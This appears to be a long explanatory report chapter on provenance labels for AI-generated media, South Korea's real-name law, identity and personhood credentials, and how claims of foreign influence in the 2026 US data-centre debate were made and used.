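IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, found that most of the failures occurred because AI companies and platforms used different metadata formats. OpenAI and Google put their notices in a C2PA record, while Meta used an older type of photo metadata. LinkedIn read only C2PA records, so it caught everything from OpenAI and Google and nothing from Meta. Instagram did the reverse. Pinterest read both formats but couldn't interpret Google's more complicated version of the C2PA record. IPTC advised AI companies to use both formats.

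In one respect, these tests probably overstate how well the system works, because Indicator used tools whose makers support labelling, and a propagandist can pick others. The tests also don't measure how often platforms label genuine photographs as AI-made. Indicator posted only AI material, so a platform that labelled everything would have scored 100%.

Outside social media, credentials are rare. IPTC's Metawatch project collects images from websites and checks them for C2PA records. Up to 1 July, it had found records in 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%), according to IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026). Thirteen of the 15 passed the checks, one had changed since it was signed, and one had an expired certificate. Four were on IPTC's own site. OpenAI had signed six, more than any other company, and no camera maker had signed any.

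That is not much for a standard with more than 500 member organisations, though cameras that sign their pictures are recent. In 2025, Sony released a video camera that adds credentials, and Google released the Pixel 10, which also adds them. Google has since extended the feature to video on the Pixel 8 and later phones.

Google has also begun to combine the two kinds of evidence. Since November 2025, people have been able to ask its Gemini app whether an image carries a SynthID watermark. According to Search Engine Journal, Google added the check to Search in May 2026 and said it would bring it to Chrome and check C2PA records as well. Combining them makes sense because a C2PA record can describe an image's whole history but is easily lost, while a watermark survives better but can hold little information.

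Tarre (2026), in *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome*, reports that Google has put SynthID in more than 100 billion images and videos. Sha (2026), in *Google is Bringing SynthID and C2PA Verification to Search and Chrome*, reports that OpenAI, the Korean company Kakao and the voice company ElevenLabs are adopting it this year, as Nvidia did last year. If a check finds no SynthID watermark, the picture may still come from an AI model that doesn't add one.

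### What the law now requires

Governments have started to make marking compulsory. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies whose systems generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form. This duty has covered new systems since 2 August 2026. According to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me* (2026), a later amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December, so the extension has just run out. Chatbots must also tell people that they are talking to a machine.

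People and organisations that use AI must themselves disclose deepfakes and any AI-written text they publish on matters of public interest. Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary ‘Code of Practice’* (2026) notes an exception for material that has had human review or editorial control. An invented newspaper might claim this exception by having somebody glance at each article. However, the Act also expects a real person or company to take editorial responsibility, which the French agency's fictitious journalists could not do. Systems that only help with standard editing don't have to mark their output, which should protect a foreign scholar who asks for grammar corrections. Breaches can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation.

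California's law took effect on the same day in August. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains that AI services with more than a million monthly users must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio they generate, let users add a visible one, and provide a free detection tool. The law doesn't cover text, as the National Law Review points out, so it wouldn't apply to the fake Texan's posts.

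From 1 January 2027, large platforms in California will have to detect provenance data and show it to users, which addresses the failures that Indicator found. According to Mayer Brown (2025), websites that offer AI models for download will also not be allowed to knowingly offer a system that omits the required disclosures. This could make unmarked models harder to find, but it can't stop someone from removing the marking step after downloading a model. Makers of cameras and phones will have to offer a hidden disclosure on devices they first produce for sale in the state from 2028.

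China acted first, and its rules require the most of individuals. Since 1 September 2025, AI services there have had to label their output both visibly and in the file's metadata, and the rules forbid tampering with the labels, according to Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025). App stores have to ask developers about their labelling, and users must declare AI-made material when they post it.

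All three sets of rules concern how content is made, so none would require a Kenyan marketer who typed 50 fake testimonials by hand to disclose anything.

### How readers react

In experiments published in 2024, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. People rated headlines labeled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or a human had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. Many readers assumed that AI had produced the whole article without human help.

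Labels may matter less for arguments. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave about 1,600 Americans AI-written messages on public policy. They told some people that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. The messages moved opinions by nearly 10 percentage points on average. The labels didn't significantly change that effect, although almost everyone who saw one believed it.

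The reason may be that readers have to take a headline on trust but can judge an argument for themselves. If so, an AI label would do little against a persuasive foreign essay but could hurt an honest foreign reporter who used AI to translate a news item.

Missing labels also affect readers. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that when some false headlines carried fact-checkers' warnings, people judged the false headlines without warnings slightly more accurate than they would have otherwise. The study tested warnings about truth, not AI, but people could easily make the same inference from AI labels. If a platform labels a third of AI images, the labels may make the other two-thirds look more genuine. Maurice Jakesch, a computational social scientist quoted by IPTC, warns that inconsistent labelling may have "unexpected consequences on online trust".

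Kevin Feng and colleagues (2023) ran the closest test of Content Credentials themselves, showing 595 people in the United States and Britain a simulated social media feed with provenance details. The details often made people rightly doubt deceptive pictures, especially when they showed that a picture combined several images. But when the record was incomplete or invalid, some people also disbelieved honest pictures, because they confused the reliability of the record with that of the picture. Since platforms routinely break records, a photographer who signs her work could end up less trusted than one who doesn't.

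### What a missing signature is worth

File provenance can't replace judging a file's content, because a genuine file can support a false claim. Some of the Overload videos about the 2026 midterms used real celebrity footage this way. Provenance also can't identify who runs an account, because most of the accounts in this debate post plain text and the rest can post genuine pictures.

Content credentials could help expose fake news branding. The Overload videos carried the CNN logo, and CNN could sign its real clips with an identity assertion. A forger couldn't sign a fake as CNN without CNN's key, so viewers could tell that a clip wasn't CNN's without anyone judging its content or tracing it to Russia. This would work only if nearly all of CNN's real clips reached viewers with the signature intact.

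The arithmetic is the same as for judging a source's testimony. Suppose a viewer thinks that a clip with the CNN logo is equally likely to be real or fake, and then finds no signature. If a share *r* of CNN's real clips arrive with their signatures intact, and no fakes have one, the odds that the clip is real fall by a factor of 1 − *r*:

| CNN clips that arrive with a working signature | Chance that an unsigned clip is really CNN's |
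|---|---|
| 0.22% | 49.9% |
| 33% | 40% |
| 67% | 25% |
| 99% | 1% |

The top row uses the share of images with credentials in IPTC's crawl. The next two rows use the share of AI images that platforms labelled in Indicator's first audit and the share that the best platforms labelled in its second. These figures measure different things, so they are only a rough guide to how many signatures would survive. At any of these rates, a viewer who treated every unsigned clip as fake would reject a lot of real news.

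## Identity checks, anonymous credentials and the cost to privacy

Even a perfect record of how a photo was made can't show who runs the account that posted it. A platform can check the owner's identity, usually by asking for a passport or another official document. That would hinder the operator in Lagos, who has no document from Texas. South Korea required such checks on its large websites for five years, and researchers have studied the results.

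### South Korea's real-name rule

In 2005 South Korea began requiring people to verify their identity before commenting on elections online. Parliament extended the requirement to the biggest portals and news sites in 2007, after anonymous users had hounded several private citizens. Lee (2012) reports in *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online* that many people also blamed malicious comments for a series of celebrity suicides. Users typically gave their name and resident registration number, a national identification number, and a credit agency checked that the two matched. They could still post under a nickname, but according to Open Net's *Internet identity verification rule struck down in 2012* (2023), the site had to keep their details until six months after the post came down so that investigators could ask for them.

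The best evidence that the rule worked comes from Cho and Kim's *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* (2012), which compared two political forums before and after the 2007 law. One belonged to a large portal and allowed nicknames, while the other belonged to a newspaper and already displayed real names.

| Posts containing swear words | 60 days before | 60 days after |
|---|---|---|
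| Nickname forum, 2007 | 5.16% | 3.71% |
| Nickname forum, same weeks of 2006 | 5.95% | 6.68% |
| Real-name forum, 2007 | 4.66% | 4.71% |

The share of posts containing swearing on the nickname forum fell by 1.45 percentage points, compared with a rise of 0.73 points a year earlier. If 2007 would otherwise have followed the 2006 pattern, the law reduced swearing by about two posts in every hundred. More than half of the drop came from people who posted over 15 times a month. Yet when Cho and Kim followed individuals who had sworn before the law, only the least active users clearly swore less, and the most active swore more. Some of the overall drop may therefore reflect a change in who was posting rather than in how individuals behaved.

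The rule may also have put people off commenting. Woo, Nah and Choi (2010), in *An empirical analysis of the effect of the real-name system*, found fewer posts, comments and participants after it took effect, and more people deleting what they had written. But their sample was small and covered only the ten days before and after the change. Cho and Kim found an early dip in posting that disappeared over six months.

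Later evidence is less favourable to the rule. By the general election of April 2012, the government had announced that it would repeal the law, and many news sites had stopped applying it. Cho and Kwon (2015), in *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming*, used this to compare 13,219 political comments on 26 sites. On the sites that still checked identities, 18.1% of comments were abusive, against 11.5% on the others. The checks themselves are unlikely to have made people ruder. Only five of the sites still applied the law, and Cho and Kwon had to assume that they did so by chance, though sites with angry readers may have had more reason to keep the checks.

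Cho and Kwon also found less abuse (10.7% against 17.0%) from people who logged in with a social media account, which let other readers see their profile. People may worry more about what their friends will think than about a record that the police might request. Those who chose to show their profile may also have been more polite to begin with.

### Why the court struck it down

The Constitutional Court of Korea unanimously struck down the rule in *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5* (2012). The judges accepted that reducing abuse was a legitimate aim, but the regulator's own research had shown no significant fall in defamatory or insulting posts. According to Global Voices' *South Korea* (2012), a study by the regulator found that 13.9% of comments were malicious in 2007 and 13.0% in 2008.

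The judges also thought that the police could find offenders in other ways, such as through IP addresses. A determined abuser could evade the rule by using somebody else's name and number, so it mostly burdened people who had done nothing wrong. The court said the rule treated citizens "as if they are all potential wrongdoers". Some citizens would not post because they couldn't be sure what the law prohibited.

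The rule had also expanded, from 37 websites in 2008 to 153 in 2009, after the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 daily users. It was harder to apply to foreign services. YouTube responded in 2009 by disabling uploads for anyone whose country setting was South Korea. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2012* (2012) lists Facebook and Twitter as exempt. The court concluded that the rule was driving Koreans to foreign sites and putting domestic companies at a disadvantage.

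Foreigners and overseas Koreans without a registration number couldn't post at all on sites that relied on it. The court said that in practice the rule wholly denied their freedom of expression. Parliament had meant to discourage insults, but its rule sorted speakers by nationality because the easiest way to check identities was a number that only some people had.

Leaks were the other danger. In July 2011 hackers stole the data of about 35 million users of Nate and Cyworld, two popular Korean services, in a country of about 50 million people. Lee reports that observers thought such breaches played a part in the ruling. Most large websites had already been checking identities at sign-up before 2007, but the law obliged them to keep storing the data.

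Real-name rules still have defenders in South Korea. *Freedom of expression and the verification of identity policy in Korea* (2012) describes the policy as a partial success that kept public support. The Constitutional Court struck down a separate rule for news sites during election campaigns in 2021, but a year later it upheld identity checks on the message boards of public institutions by five votes to four, as Choi reports in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*. According to Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2013* (2013), most websites may no longer collect registration numbers, but mobile phone companies still require them, so a single request can link a phone number given to a website to a legal name.

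### Documents collected for age checks

Many countries that would never pass a real-name law now require platforms to keep children away from certain material, and one way to prove your age is to show an identity document. Belshaw notes in *Government IDs, are becoming hacker targets* that Britain's Online Safety Act has required platforms to check users' ages since July 2025, and cites security experts who warned that the companies doing the checks would attract hackers.

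By October 2025 hackers had reached a collection of ID photos from users of Discord, a chat service popular with gamers. The company said that the government ID photos of about 70,000 users might have been exposed. PC Gamer quotes Discord as saying that a contractor had been using the photos to review "age-related appeals". Discord blamed the contractor, 5CA, which disputes this account. The photos came from people who had asked for a human to review their case. A company can delete documents promptly after a routine check and still have thousands on file because of appeals.

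Identity checks for purposes other than age have also leaked data. In July 2025 the dating-safety app Tea, which admitted only women, leaked about 13,000 selfies and identity photos that users had submitted to join. Discord later tested another verification company, Persona, on a small number of users and said it would delete their information within seven days. Fortune (2026) reported that some of Persona's front-end files, the code behind the screens that users see, had turned up online. That is much less serious than if users' passports had been found there.

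A leaked passport scan does more harm than a leaked password because its owner can't change their face or date of birth. It could also reveal to the Iranian government which account belongs to the exiled Iranian journalist.

### What China, Britain and the European Union now require

China requires platforms to identify users before letting them post. *Real Names and Responsible Speech* observes that ruling parties tend to favour real-name policies to silence criticism. Since July 2025 Chinese users have also been able to get a state "cyberspace ID". They show the authorities their identity document and face once, then sign in to participating platforms with a code. Officials say the system is voluntary and protects privacy. It can keep users' names from the platforms, but the state knows which user each code belongs to.

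Britain's Online Safety Act treats identity differently from age. It provides for the largest platforms to offer adults a way to verify who they are, and to let users filter out people who haven't. Verification is optional, but people who don't verify may have fewer readers.

The European Union requires its member states to offer every citizen and resident a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. A wallet is an app that holds official credentials and can show one fact, such as that the holder is over 18, without revealing the rest of the document. Using it is voluntary, but very large platforms must accept it from users who want to log in with it, and services may not refuse pseudonyms unless the law requires identification. The EU's approach therefore leaves more room for anonymity than South Korea's did, although a government still issues or approves each wallet.

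### What AI developers ask for

AI companies have started to check documents too. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company is introducing checks "for a few use cases", and that users might be asked to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities or during routine integrity checks. Users need a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Persona, the company from Discord's test, collects and holds the images. Anthropic can look at them, for example to review an appeal, but says it doesn't copy them, train models on them or use them for anything except confirming who people are. It will hand the images over if the law requires it to.

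In April 2025 OpenAI began requiring organisations to have someone show a government ID before they can use some of its more advanced models through its developer interface. ChatGPT users whose age OpenAI's software has underestimated can correct the mistake through Persona, an identity-verification company.

Neither company presents these checks as a way to sort users by nationality, and the checks would do that badly, because a document identifies the user but not the client they are working for. The staff of LKM, the French agency with 70 invented news sites, could all have shown genuine French passports.

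Identity checks would do more to stop people who pose as many customers. One person in rural Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to write false news, and could hardly have opened so many with one identity card. But AI tools can now produce a convincing selfie of a person holding a licence, and criminals sell photographs of real people with their passports. That may be why Anthropic refuses scans, screenshots and digital IDs.

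Anthropic's checks also pose a privacy risk that South Korea's websites did not. People tell a chatbot things they would never post, and show it drafts they decide not to publish. If our journalist had to verify their identity, one company could link their passport to every question they had asked about their sources, legal position or fear of arrest. But a company can stop one person from opening 29 accounts without knowing who that person is, as long as it can tell that the accounts belong to the same person.

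### Proving that you are one person

Personhood credentials would let a company limit each person to one account without learning anyone's name. The idea took its present form in 2024, when researchers were worried that AI would soon make fake users indistinguishable from real ones. One version works like this:

1. You show an issuer, such as a government office or a charity, evidence that you are a real person who hasn't enrolled before. The evidence could be a passport, an iris scan, or the word of people who are already enrolled.
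2. Your phone creates a secret key and a matching public key. The issuer lets you add one public key to its list of valid keys. It records that somebody has used your passport, but not which key you added.
3. When you join a website, your phone proves that its secret key matches one of the keys on the list, without showing which.
4. Your phone combines the secret key with the website's name to produce a pseudonym for that site.

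In simplified form, with H as a hash function like the one that ties a content credential to its photo:

pseudonym = H(secret key, website)

Your phone therefore proves that it knows a secret key matching a key on the issuer's list, and that it used this secret key to make the pseudonym. You get the same pseudonym every time you return to a site, so the site can refuse you a second account or keep you out after a ban. On another site you get an unrelated pseudonym, and the two companies can't tell from the credentials that they have the same customer, even if they and the issuer compare records.

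A zero-knowledge proof lets you prove that you have a key without showing it, and a familiar example shows how one can work. Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball, and a colour-blind friend who thinks they are identical. He holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows you them again. You tell him whether he swapped them. Someone who couldn't see a difference would guess right half the time, and would get through 20 rounds by luck only about once in a million attempts. Your friend becomes convinced that the balls differ but doesn't learn which is red. With a credential, the proof is mathematical and the website takes your friend's place, so it can verify that the statement is true but gets no other information from the proof.

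If an issuer keeps no record of which key is yours, it can't cancel your credential when somebody steals your phone, so credentials may have to expire quickly. The time you enrol can reveal which key is yours. If you were the only person to enrol one morning and one new key appeared on the list, anyone with records of both events could link that key to you.

A system with one issuer would be best at limiting each person to one account, but that issuer would have enormous power over who could take part online, so proponents want several issuers. If a website accepts three, a determined person may be able to open three accounts, still far fewer than the thousand fake X accounts that the firm in Istanbul was selling.

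Personhood credentials could limit how many accounts each person holds without anyone asking where that person is from. The limit would stop one person from posing as a crowd, so the credentials suit people who want to judge speakers by concealment rather than nationality. They don't stop someone from lying through a single account or letting a chatbot write everything posted there.

### Adding a country

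The credential could also show a speaker's country of origin. The issuer would record a country beside each key, and the phone would prove, for example, that its key is on the list and that the country beside it is Nigeria. The website would learn the country but not the name. A new issuer may not be necessary, because modern passports contain a chip with data that the issuing state has signed, including the holder's nationality. Software can use that signature to produce a zero-knowledge proof of nationality.

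A country proof would be much harder to fake than an IP address, but it would show only what a person's official documents record. The table gives the result for each of the six speakers, first if the issuer went by nationality and then if it went by place of residence.

| Speaker | Proof of nationality | Proof of residence |
|---|---|---|
| Operator in Lagos | Nigeria | Nigeria |
| American student in Berlin | United States | Germany, if registered there |
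| Russian citizen in Ohio | Russia | United States |
| Secretly paid American commentator | United States | United States |
| Exiled Iranian journalist | Iran, if they still have a valid passport | The country of exile |
| Foreign scholar | Their own country | Their own country |

Only the commentator gets "United States" in both columns, and the commentator is the one working for a foreign government.

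The country that issued a travel document may also differ from the holder's country of citizenship. A refugee who can't get a passport from home may travel on a document from the country that took them in, so "issued by Germany" could describe an Iranian who has never been a German citizen. People with two nationalities could show whichever passport was more convenient. Asenath Steiman, one of the plaintiffs who wanted to donate to American candidates, was a citizen of both Canada and Israel.

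The operator in Lagos would presumably offer no proof. As with unsigned news clips, readers could infer something from its absence only if nearly all real Texans had proved where they were from. That would mean persuading millions of Americans to show a passport, which many don't have, or some other official document, to deal with a much smaller number of impostors.

### How quickly a crowd shrinks

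A country proof doesn't name anyone, so it may seem harmless. The difficulty is that people also reveal things in what they write. Suppose somebody has proved that they come from a country of 10 million people. Their posts suggest that they live in a city with 1% of the population, and mention an age (one year out of about 80) and a profession that one person in 500 has. The number of people who fit is:

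10,000,000 × 1/100 × 1/80 × 1/500 = 2.5

Each fact alone fits at least 20,000 people in the country, but only two or three people fit all of them, and one more remark about a sister or a bad knee would probably identify the person. This estimate assumes the facts are independent, which is not entirely true. If the profession is four times as common in that city as elsewhere, about ten people fit. That is still a short list for an employer or a secret police force. Language models can now gather such clues from years of posts.

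The credential proved only the country, but knowing the country often makes other clues usable. A reader can learn a great deal from a writer's mention of "the big hospital in our second city", but only if they know which country the writer is in. People from small countries also lose more privacy, because fewer people share their country. About one person in six lives in India, while roughly one in 800 lives in any given country of 10 million.

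The calculation also assumes that everyone in the country has a credential. If only 5% have enrolled, the crowd starts at 500,000 people, and on average 0.125 of them would match the description by chance. The writer would usually be the only one who fits, so the people who sign up first would get the least protection.

Our journalist could be even easier to find. Suppose a platform shows both nationality and location, and 400 Iranian citizens live in the country where the journalist has settled. If their ages are spread evenly over 80 years, about five of them are any particular age, and the journalist's choice of topics could narrow the search further.

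An issuer could reduce the risk by certifying a less specific fact. A credential for "citizen of an EU country" would leave a hostile reader with the second cities of 27 countries to search. One for "not a citizen of the United States" would leave almost the whole world, and would be enough for a reader who only wants to know whether the speaker is American.

### Who can't get a credential

About 850 million people have no official identity document. If websites began to expect credentials based on passports, these people would drop out of online debate, as foreigners without a registration number did on South Korean websites. An exile whose passport has expired may have to ask the government they fled for a new one.

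Proponents reply that issuers don't have to be governments. A charity could enrol refugees, and people could vouch for one another. About 3.3 billion people lack an official digital identity for online transactions, so a credential that was easier to get could include more people than it excluded. Websites could also require the credential only for extra features and leave ordinary posting open to everyone.

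Existing systems partly support this reply. *Personhood Credentials* (2025) compared tools for verifying people and found that they accept very different evidence, including selfies, iris scans, identity documents and vouching. Five of the systems were centralised, and governments ran most of those. Vouching works for people without identity documents, but it does not reliably show that somebody has enrolled only once, because a person with two circles of friends may be able to enrol twice.

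Biometrics do this better, since nearly everyone has a usable face, finger or iris. The largest project of this kind is World, formerly Worldcoin, which scans people's irises with a metal sphere and had 6 million sign-ups by July 2024. It opened in the United States in 2025. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, co-founded the company behind it. Several governments have restricted the project, and in May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete the biometric data it had collected there.

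Some critics' objections go beyond how data is handled. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that human personhood could lose its value, and describes a "human as biometric signal" scenario as one plausible way this could happen. Someone the scanner failed to recognise would have to persuade a company that they are a real person.

### Whom the issuer answers to

An issuer decides who counts as a person, and a hostile government could refuse credentials to its critics. Proponents answer that people should have a choice of issuers, that outsiders should audit them, and that an issuer who can't see where you use your credential can't punish you for what you say there. That last protection is an advantage over China's cyberspace ID, and over South Korea's rule, which kept users' names available to investigators.

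The cryptography doesn't protect against an issuer that lies. The Russian state could certify 10,000 Russians who don't exist, and a website that accepted its credentials would count them all as real people. If the website refused Russian credentials, it would shut out every Russian who had no other way to enrol. Somebody would have to decide which governments' credentials to accept, so a system designed to ignore nationality would be sorting people by country.

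Anonymity protects wrongdoers as well. South Korea's parliament wanted people defamed by anonymous users to be able to find out whom to sue. A website that uses personhood credentials can ban an abuser for good, but it can't give the abuser's name to a victim or a court. Justice Scalia objected to anonymous leaflets partly because wrongdoers could avoid being identified, and zero-knowledge proofs make that objection harder to answer.

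### Selling and lending

The operator in Lagos could also pay an American to lend a credential. One credential would be enough to run a fake Texan account, which might have 50,000 followers. Proponents concede that they can't fully prevent lending, but argue that it gets expensive at scale because each person has only a few credentials to lend and would be reluctant to risk being banned from a service they use. Issuers can also make holders prove from time to time that they still have the credential.

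How much a credential requirement helps depends on the budget of whoever is trying to get around it. If Americans would lend their credentials for $50 each, a thousand accounts would cost $50,000, which is probably too much for someone who runs them for advertising income. But prosecutors say that RT sent its Tennessee company about $9.7 million, enough to borrow 194,000 credentials at that price. A state might not need to borrow any, since that money paid for videos by real Americans under their own names.

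Large numbers of loans would also be risky because any lender could talk to a journalist or the police, whereas a fake account on an ordinary platform involves no lender who could expose it.

### When a voluntary proof stops being voluntary

Proponents say that nobody should have to use a personhood credential to take part in ordinary online life. But people may come to distrust anyone who doesn't have one, even if no law or platform requires it. Imagine 1,000 accounts, of which 900 belong to honest people and 100 to impostors who can't get the proof:

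| Honest people who prove themselves | Accounts without a proof | Impostors among those accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 450 | 550 | 18% |
| 800 | 200 | 50% |
| 890 | 110 | 91% |

Each honest person who offers the proof makes the remaining accounts look more suspicious, which gives the next honest person a reason to offer it too. Economists call this unraveling. In the last row, only ten honest people have not offered the proof. They are likely to be those who can't get a credential or are afraid to, such as our journalist, and readers would now be right to suspect any account without the proof.

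The same thing could happen with a proof of country, and it could happen faster if platforms ranked accounts with the proof above those without it. Britain's plan to let users filter out unverified people would add to the pressure.

Proponents recognise this danger. They suggest that platforms keep credentials optional and accept several kinds, and they point to legal limits such as the Indian Supreme Court's ruling that banks can't require the national biometric ID to open an account. But they also want governments to promote credentials, for instance in public consultations. Bots submitted nearly 18 million comments to one on an American internet rule in 2017. Credentials are of little use if few people hold them, so proponents have to encourage people to use them routinely, which makes refusing look suspicious.

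Proofs of age are likely to spread first, because the law already requires age checks. In 2025 Google added zero-knowledge proofs of age to its Wallet app and published the code for others to use, and the European Commission released a prototype app that proves only that its user is over 18. A person who shows one of these proofs reveals far less than the Discord users who sent in their passports. But once millions of people carry such an app, it would take only a small software change to ask for their country as well.

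## Who makes the attributions, and how they are used in politics

Few people have digital proof of their country yet, so readers usually learn that a campaign is foreign because a company, an agency or a researcher announces it. Ohlin expected that officials could do this neutrally, because they would look only at where a message came from. In the 2026 American debate over AI data centres, some of the most prominent announcements about foreign involvement came from people who wanted to build the centres.

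### What OpenAI found

In June 2026 OpenAI reported that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT users who had probably worked from China. It called the first group's campaign "Data Center Bandwagon". The users wrote in Simplified Chinese, connected through VPNs, and asked for short English comments and cartoons, which then appeared on X under the names of supposed Americans. The posts claimed that data centres were driving up demand for electricity and that ordinary households were paying for it.

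Language and VPNs couldn't show who employed these people, but the work reports they had asked ChatGPT to polish offered more evidence. One report explained how to build believable Facebook personas out of posts about daily life, and recommended keeping backup accounts. The users also asked ChatGPT for personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known online as Teacher Li, which it refused to write. An American opponent of data centres would have had little reason to request these attacks. OpenAI concluded that the users were probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. It didn't name the company or publish the work reports.

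Some of what the users spread was accurate, including links to genuine news stories about capacity auctions, in which power plants bid for contracts to be available in a future year and customers pay the cost through their bills. According to The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*, one such auction, held by the grid operator PJM, had cleared at the highest price the rules allowed and still fell short of PJM's reliability target. The users deceived people by posing as invented Americans, so a rule against concealment would cover the campaign without anyone having to judge claims about electricity prices.

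The second campaign, "Tech and Tariffs", attacked American trade policy. Its users asked about protests and petitions in the vocabulary of China's public security system, and one of them called his or her accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform together. OpenAI could not establish which institution the users belonged to. It put Tech and Tariffs in Category One, the lowest on the Breakout Scale, because most of the posts drew little or no response. It did not assign a category to Data Center Bandwagon, but found "no evidence of meaningful breakout beyond its own activity".

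Ben Nimmo, who devised the scale and now leads OpenAI's investigations, told reporters that "the debate existed already" and that he saw no sign that China had succeeded in interfering in it, according to WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm*. The report calls the debate legitimate and says the operators exploited worries that people already had. Publishing a failed operation is still useful because other platforms can look for the same accounts, and the public learns what an operator is trying before the operator gets better at it.

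But OpenAI needs data centres, and its report describes them as "a foundation of US technological leadership". The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026) called the timing convenient. The company was also investigating accounts that had attacked it. Some accounts that interacted with the second campaign had claimed that ChatGPT leaked its users' data, which OpenAI says is entirely false. These interests don't make the finding wrong, and an outside researcher later matched some of the posts, but a company with billions of dollars at stake chose which operation to describe and how.

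### How the finding travelled

People were accusing China before OpenAI published anything. In May, Kevin O'Leary, a television personality who was investing in a huge data centre in Utah, said that his staff had examined IP addresses and found "two cells" in the state. O'Leary is openly Canadian, so by citizenship he was himself a foreign speaker in the dispute. He named a nonprofit, Alliance for a Better Utah, and a political consultancy, Elevate Strategies, and both denied it. NPR checked the nonprofit's tax documents and found that its revenue in 2024 was about $200,000, which was normal for the past decade. *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026) reports that O'Leary later said he had "no evidence" and now faces a defamation suit.

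A week before OpenAI's report, three senior Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the FBI and White House advisers for a briefing. They cited "evidence that strongly suggests foreign influence campaigns", according to Gizmodo's *Republicans claim anti data center movement is a Chinese psy op*. E&E News' *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition* says they pointed to funding relationships, overlapping messages and "ideological alignment" between foreign-linked actors and some American groups. Overlapping messages are weak evidence, because if electricity bills are rising, Chinese state television and an angry customer in Virginia will both say so.

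TechNet, a technology trade group, welcomed the request. Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026), in *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, correctly predicted that OpenAI's findings would fuel such claims. FDD, a Washington national security institute, used the findings in *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026) to argue for sanctions on Chinese influence contractors and the officials who hire them. Those sanctions would fall on the people responsible, but FDD also suggested visa restrictions, which could affect many others if officials drew them broadly.

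Industry groups compiled lists of hostile posts from abroad. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* gives a sample. An account in Africa wrote that a Meta data centre in Georgia had ruined its neighbours' water pressure, a claim taken from reporting in *The New York Times* and elsewhere. A user in Poland repeated, in capital letters, a prediction that the head of the investment firm BlackRock really had made. A Facebook page called "Indiana Life", with 44,000 followers, was run from Bangladesh. None of the accounts in the sample was in China, and the groups admitted they couldn't say precisely how many posts China or its proxies were behind.

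The lists also lack a comparison. X labelled about 1.6% of political accounts claiming to be American as based abroad. If 100,000 such accounts criticised data centres, a search would probably find roughly 1,600 labelled as foreign, even if nobody had organised a campaign. Foreign accounts that praised data centres would be just as easy to find, but the groups had no reason to list them.

The people who run pages like "Indiana Life" are probably more like our operator in Lagos than a Chinese propaganda office. 404 Media's *AI grifters are making anti data center slop with AI* found hundreds of Facebook pages with names like "Life in Texas" that posted AI-generated pictures of farmland with slogans mown into it. The article treats the pages as a sign of what worries Americans. Spammers look for subjects people already care about, so the pages are better evidence that data centres were unpopular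 than that foreigners made them unpopular.

### Two hundred accounts

In late August X announced that it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. It said 200 of them, or about one in a thousand, had posted about AI and energy "in a manner that could manipulate a legitimate debate", as quoted in Fox Business' *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*. X didn't say what the rest were doing, how it had tied the farm to China, or whether anyone had read the posts. Elon Musk, who owns X, also runs AI businesses that depend on data centres.

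Axios headlined Walker's (2026) article *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, but the article described the opposition to data centers as "very real" and cited poll figures as evidence.

Darren Linvill at Clemson University checked X's announcement by searching his laboratory's data from suspended X accounts for *capacityauction*, an obscure hashtag visible in X's own screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. "No real humans saw these posts about data centers," he told Business Insider. X's announcement had 3.2 million views. Linvill also recognised some of the posts from OpenAI's report, so anyone who treated X's announcement as separate evidence was counting one operation twice.

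In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, Renée DiResta complains that politicians were already exaggerating a network of 200 accounts into one of 200,000. DiResta helped run the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied such networks until 2024. She thinks X was right to remove this one, but she objects to people using it as an excuse to dismiss real opponents, as she says some on the left did with "Russian bots" after 2016.

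The fullest case for foreign involvement comes from *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026), by Alethea, a company that sells intelligence about online threats. It counted roughly 700 mentions of data centres in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media over six months, or about four a day. It also described covert work by Storm-1516, the Russian network that spread the accusations against James Talarico. But that work targeted a data centre in Armenia, using an invented earthquake forecast posted on an imitation of the TechCrunch news site.

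Richards accepts that the posts Alethea found are real, but argues that most of them simply repeat American journalism. Pro-Russian accounts had shared thermal images that PBS filmed, and Chinese outlets had repeated reporting by Reuters and *The New York Times*. Alethea doesn't dispute this. It told Richards that foreign actors often don't bother to fabricate anything, and that "the analysis does not attempt to measure impact". Yet in its report, Alethea foresees "material disruption" to projects and advises organisations involved in contested infrastructure, the sort of customer that buys its services, to assume that they are already targets.

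Alethea's list also includes an American candidate for state office who had posted an AI-made video attacking data centres in a Lego style that Iranian propagandists had used. Alethea concludes that investigators should examine where such material comes from, not what it looks like. By that standard, the video did not belong among foreign operations, because it came from a domestic politician.

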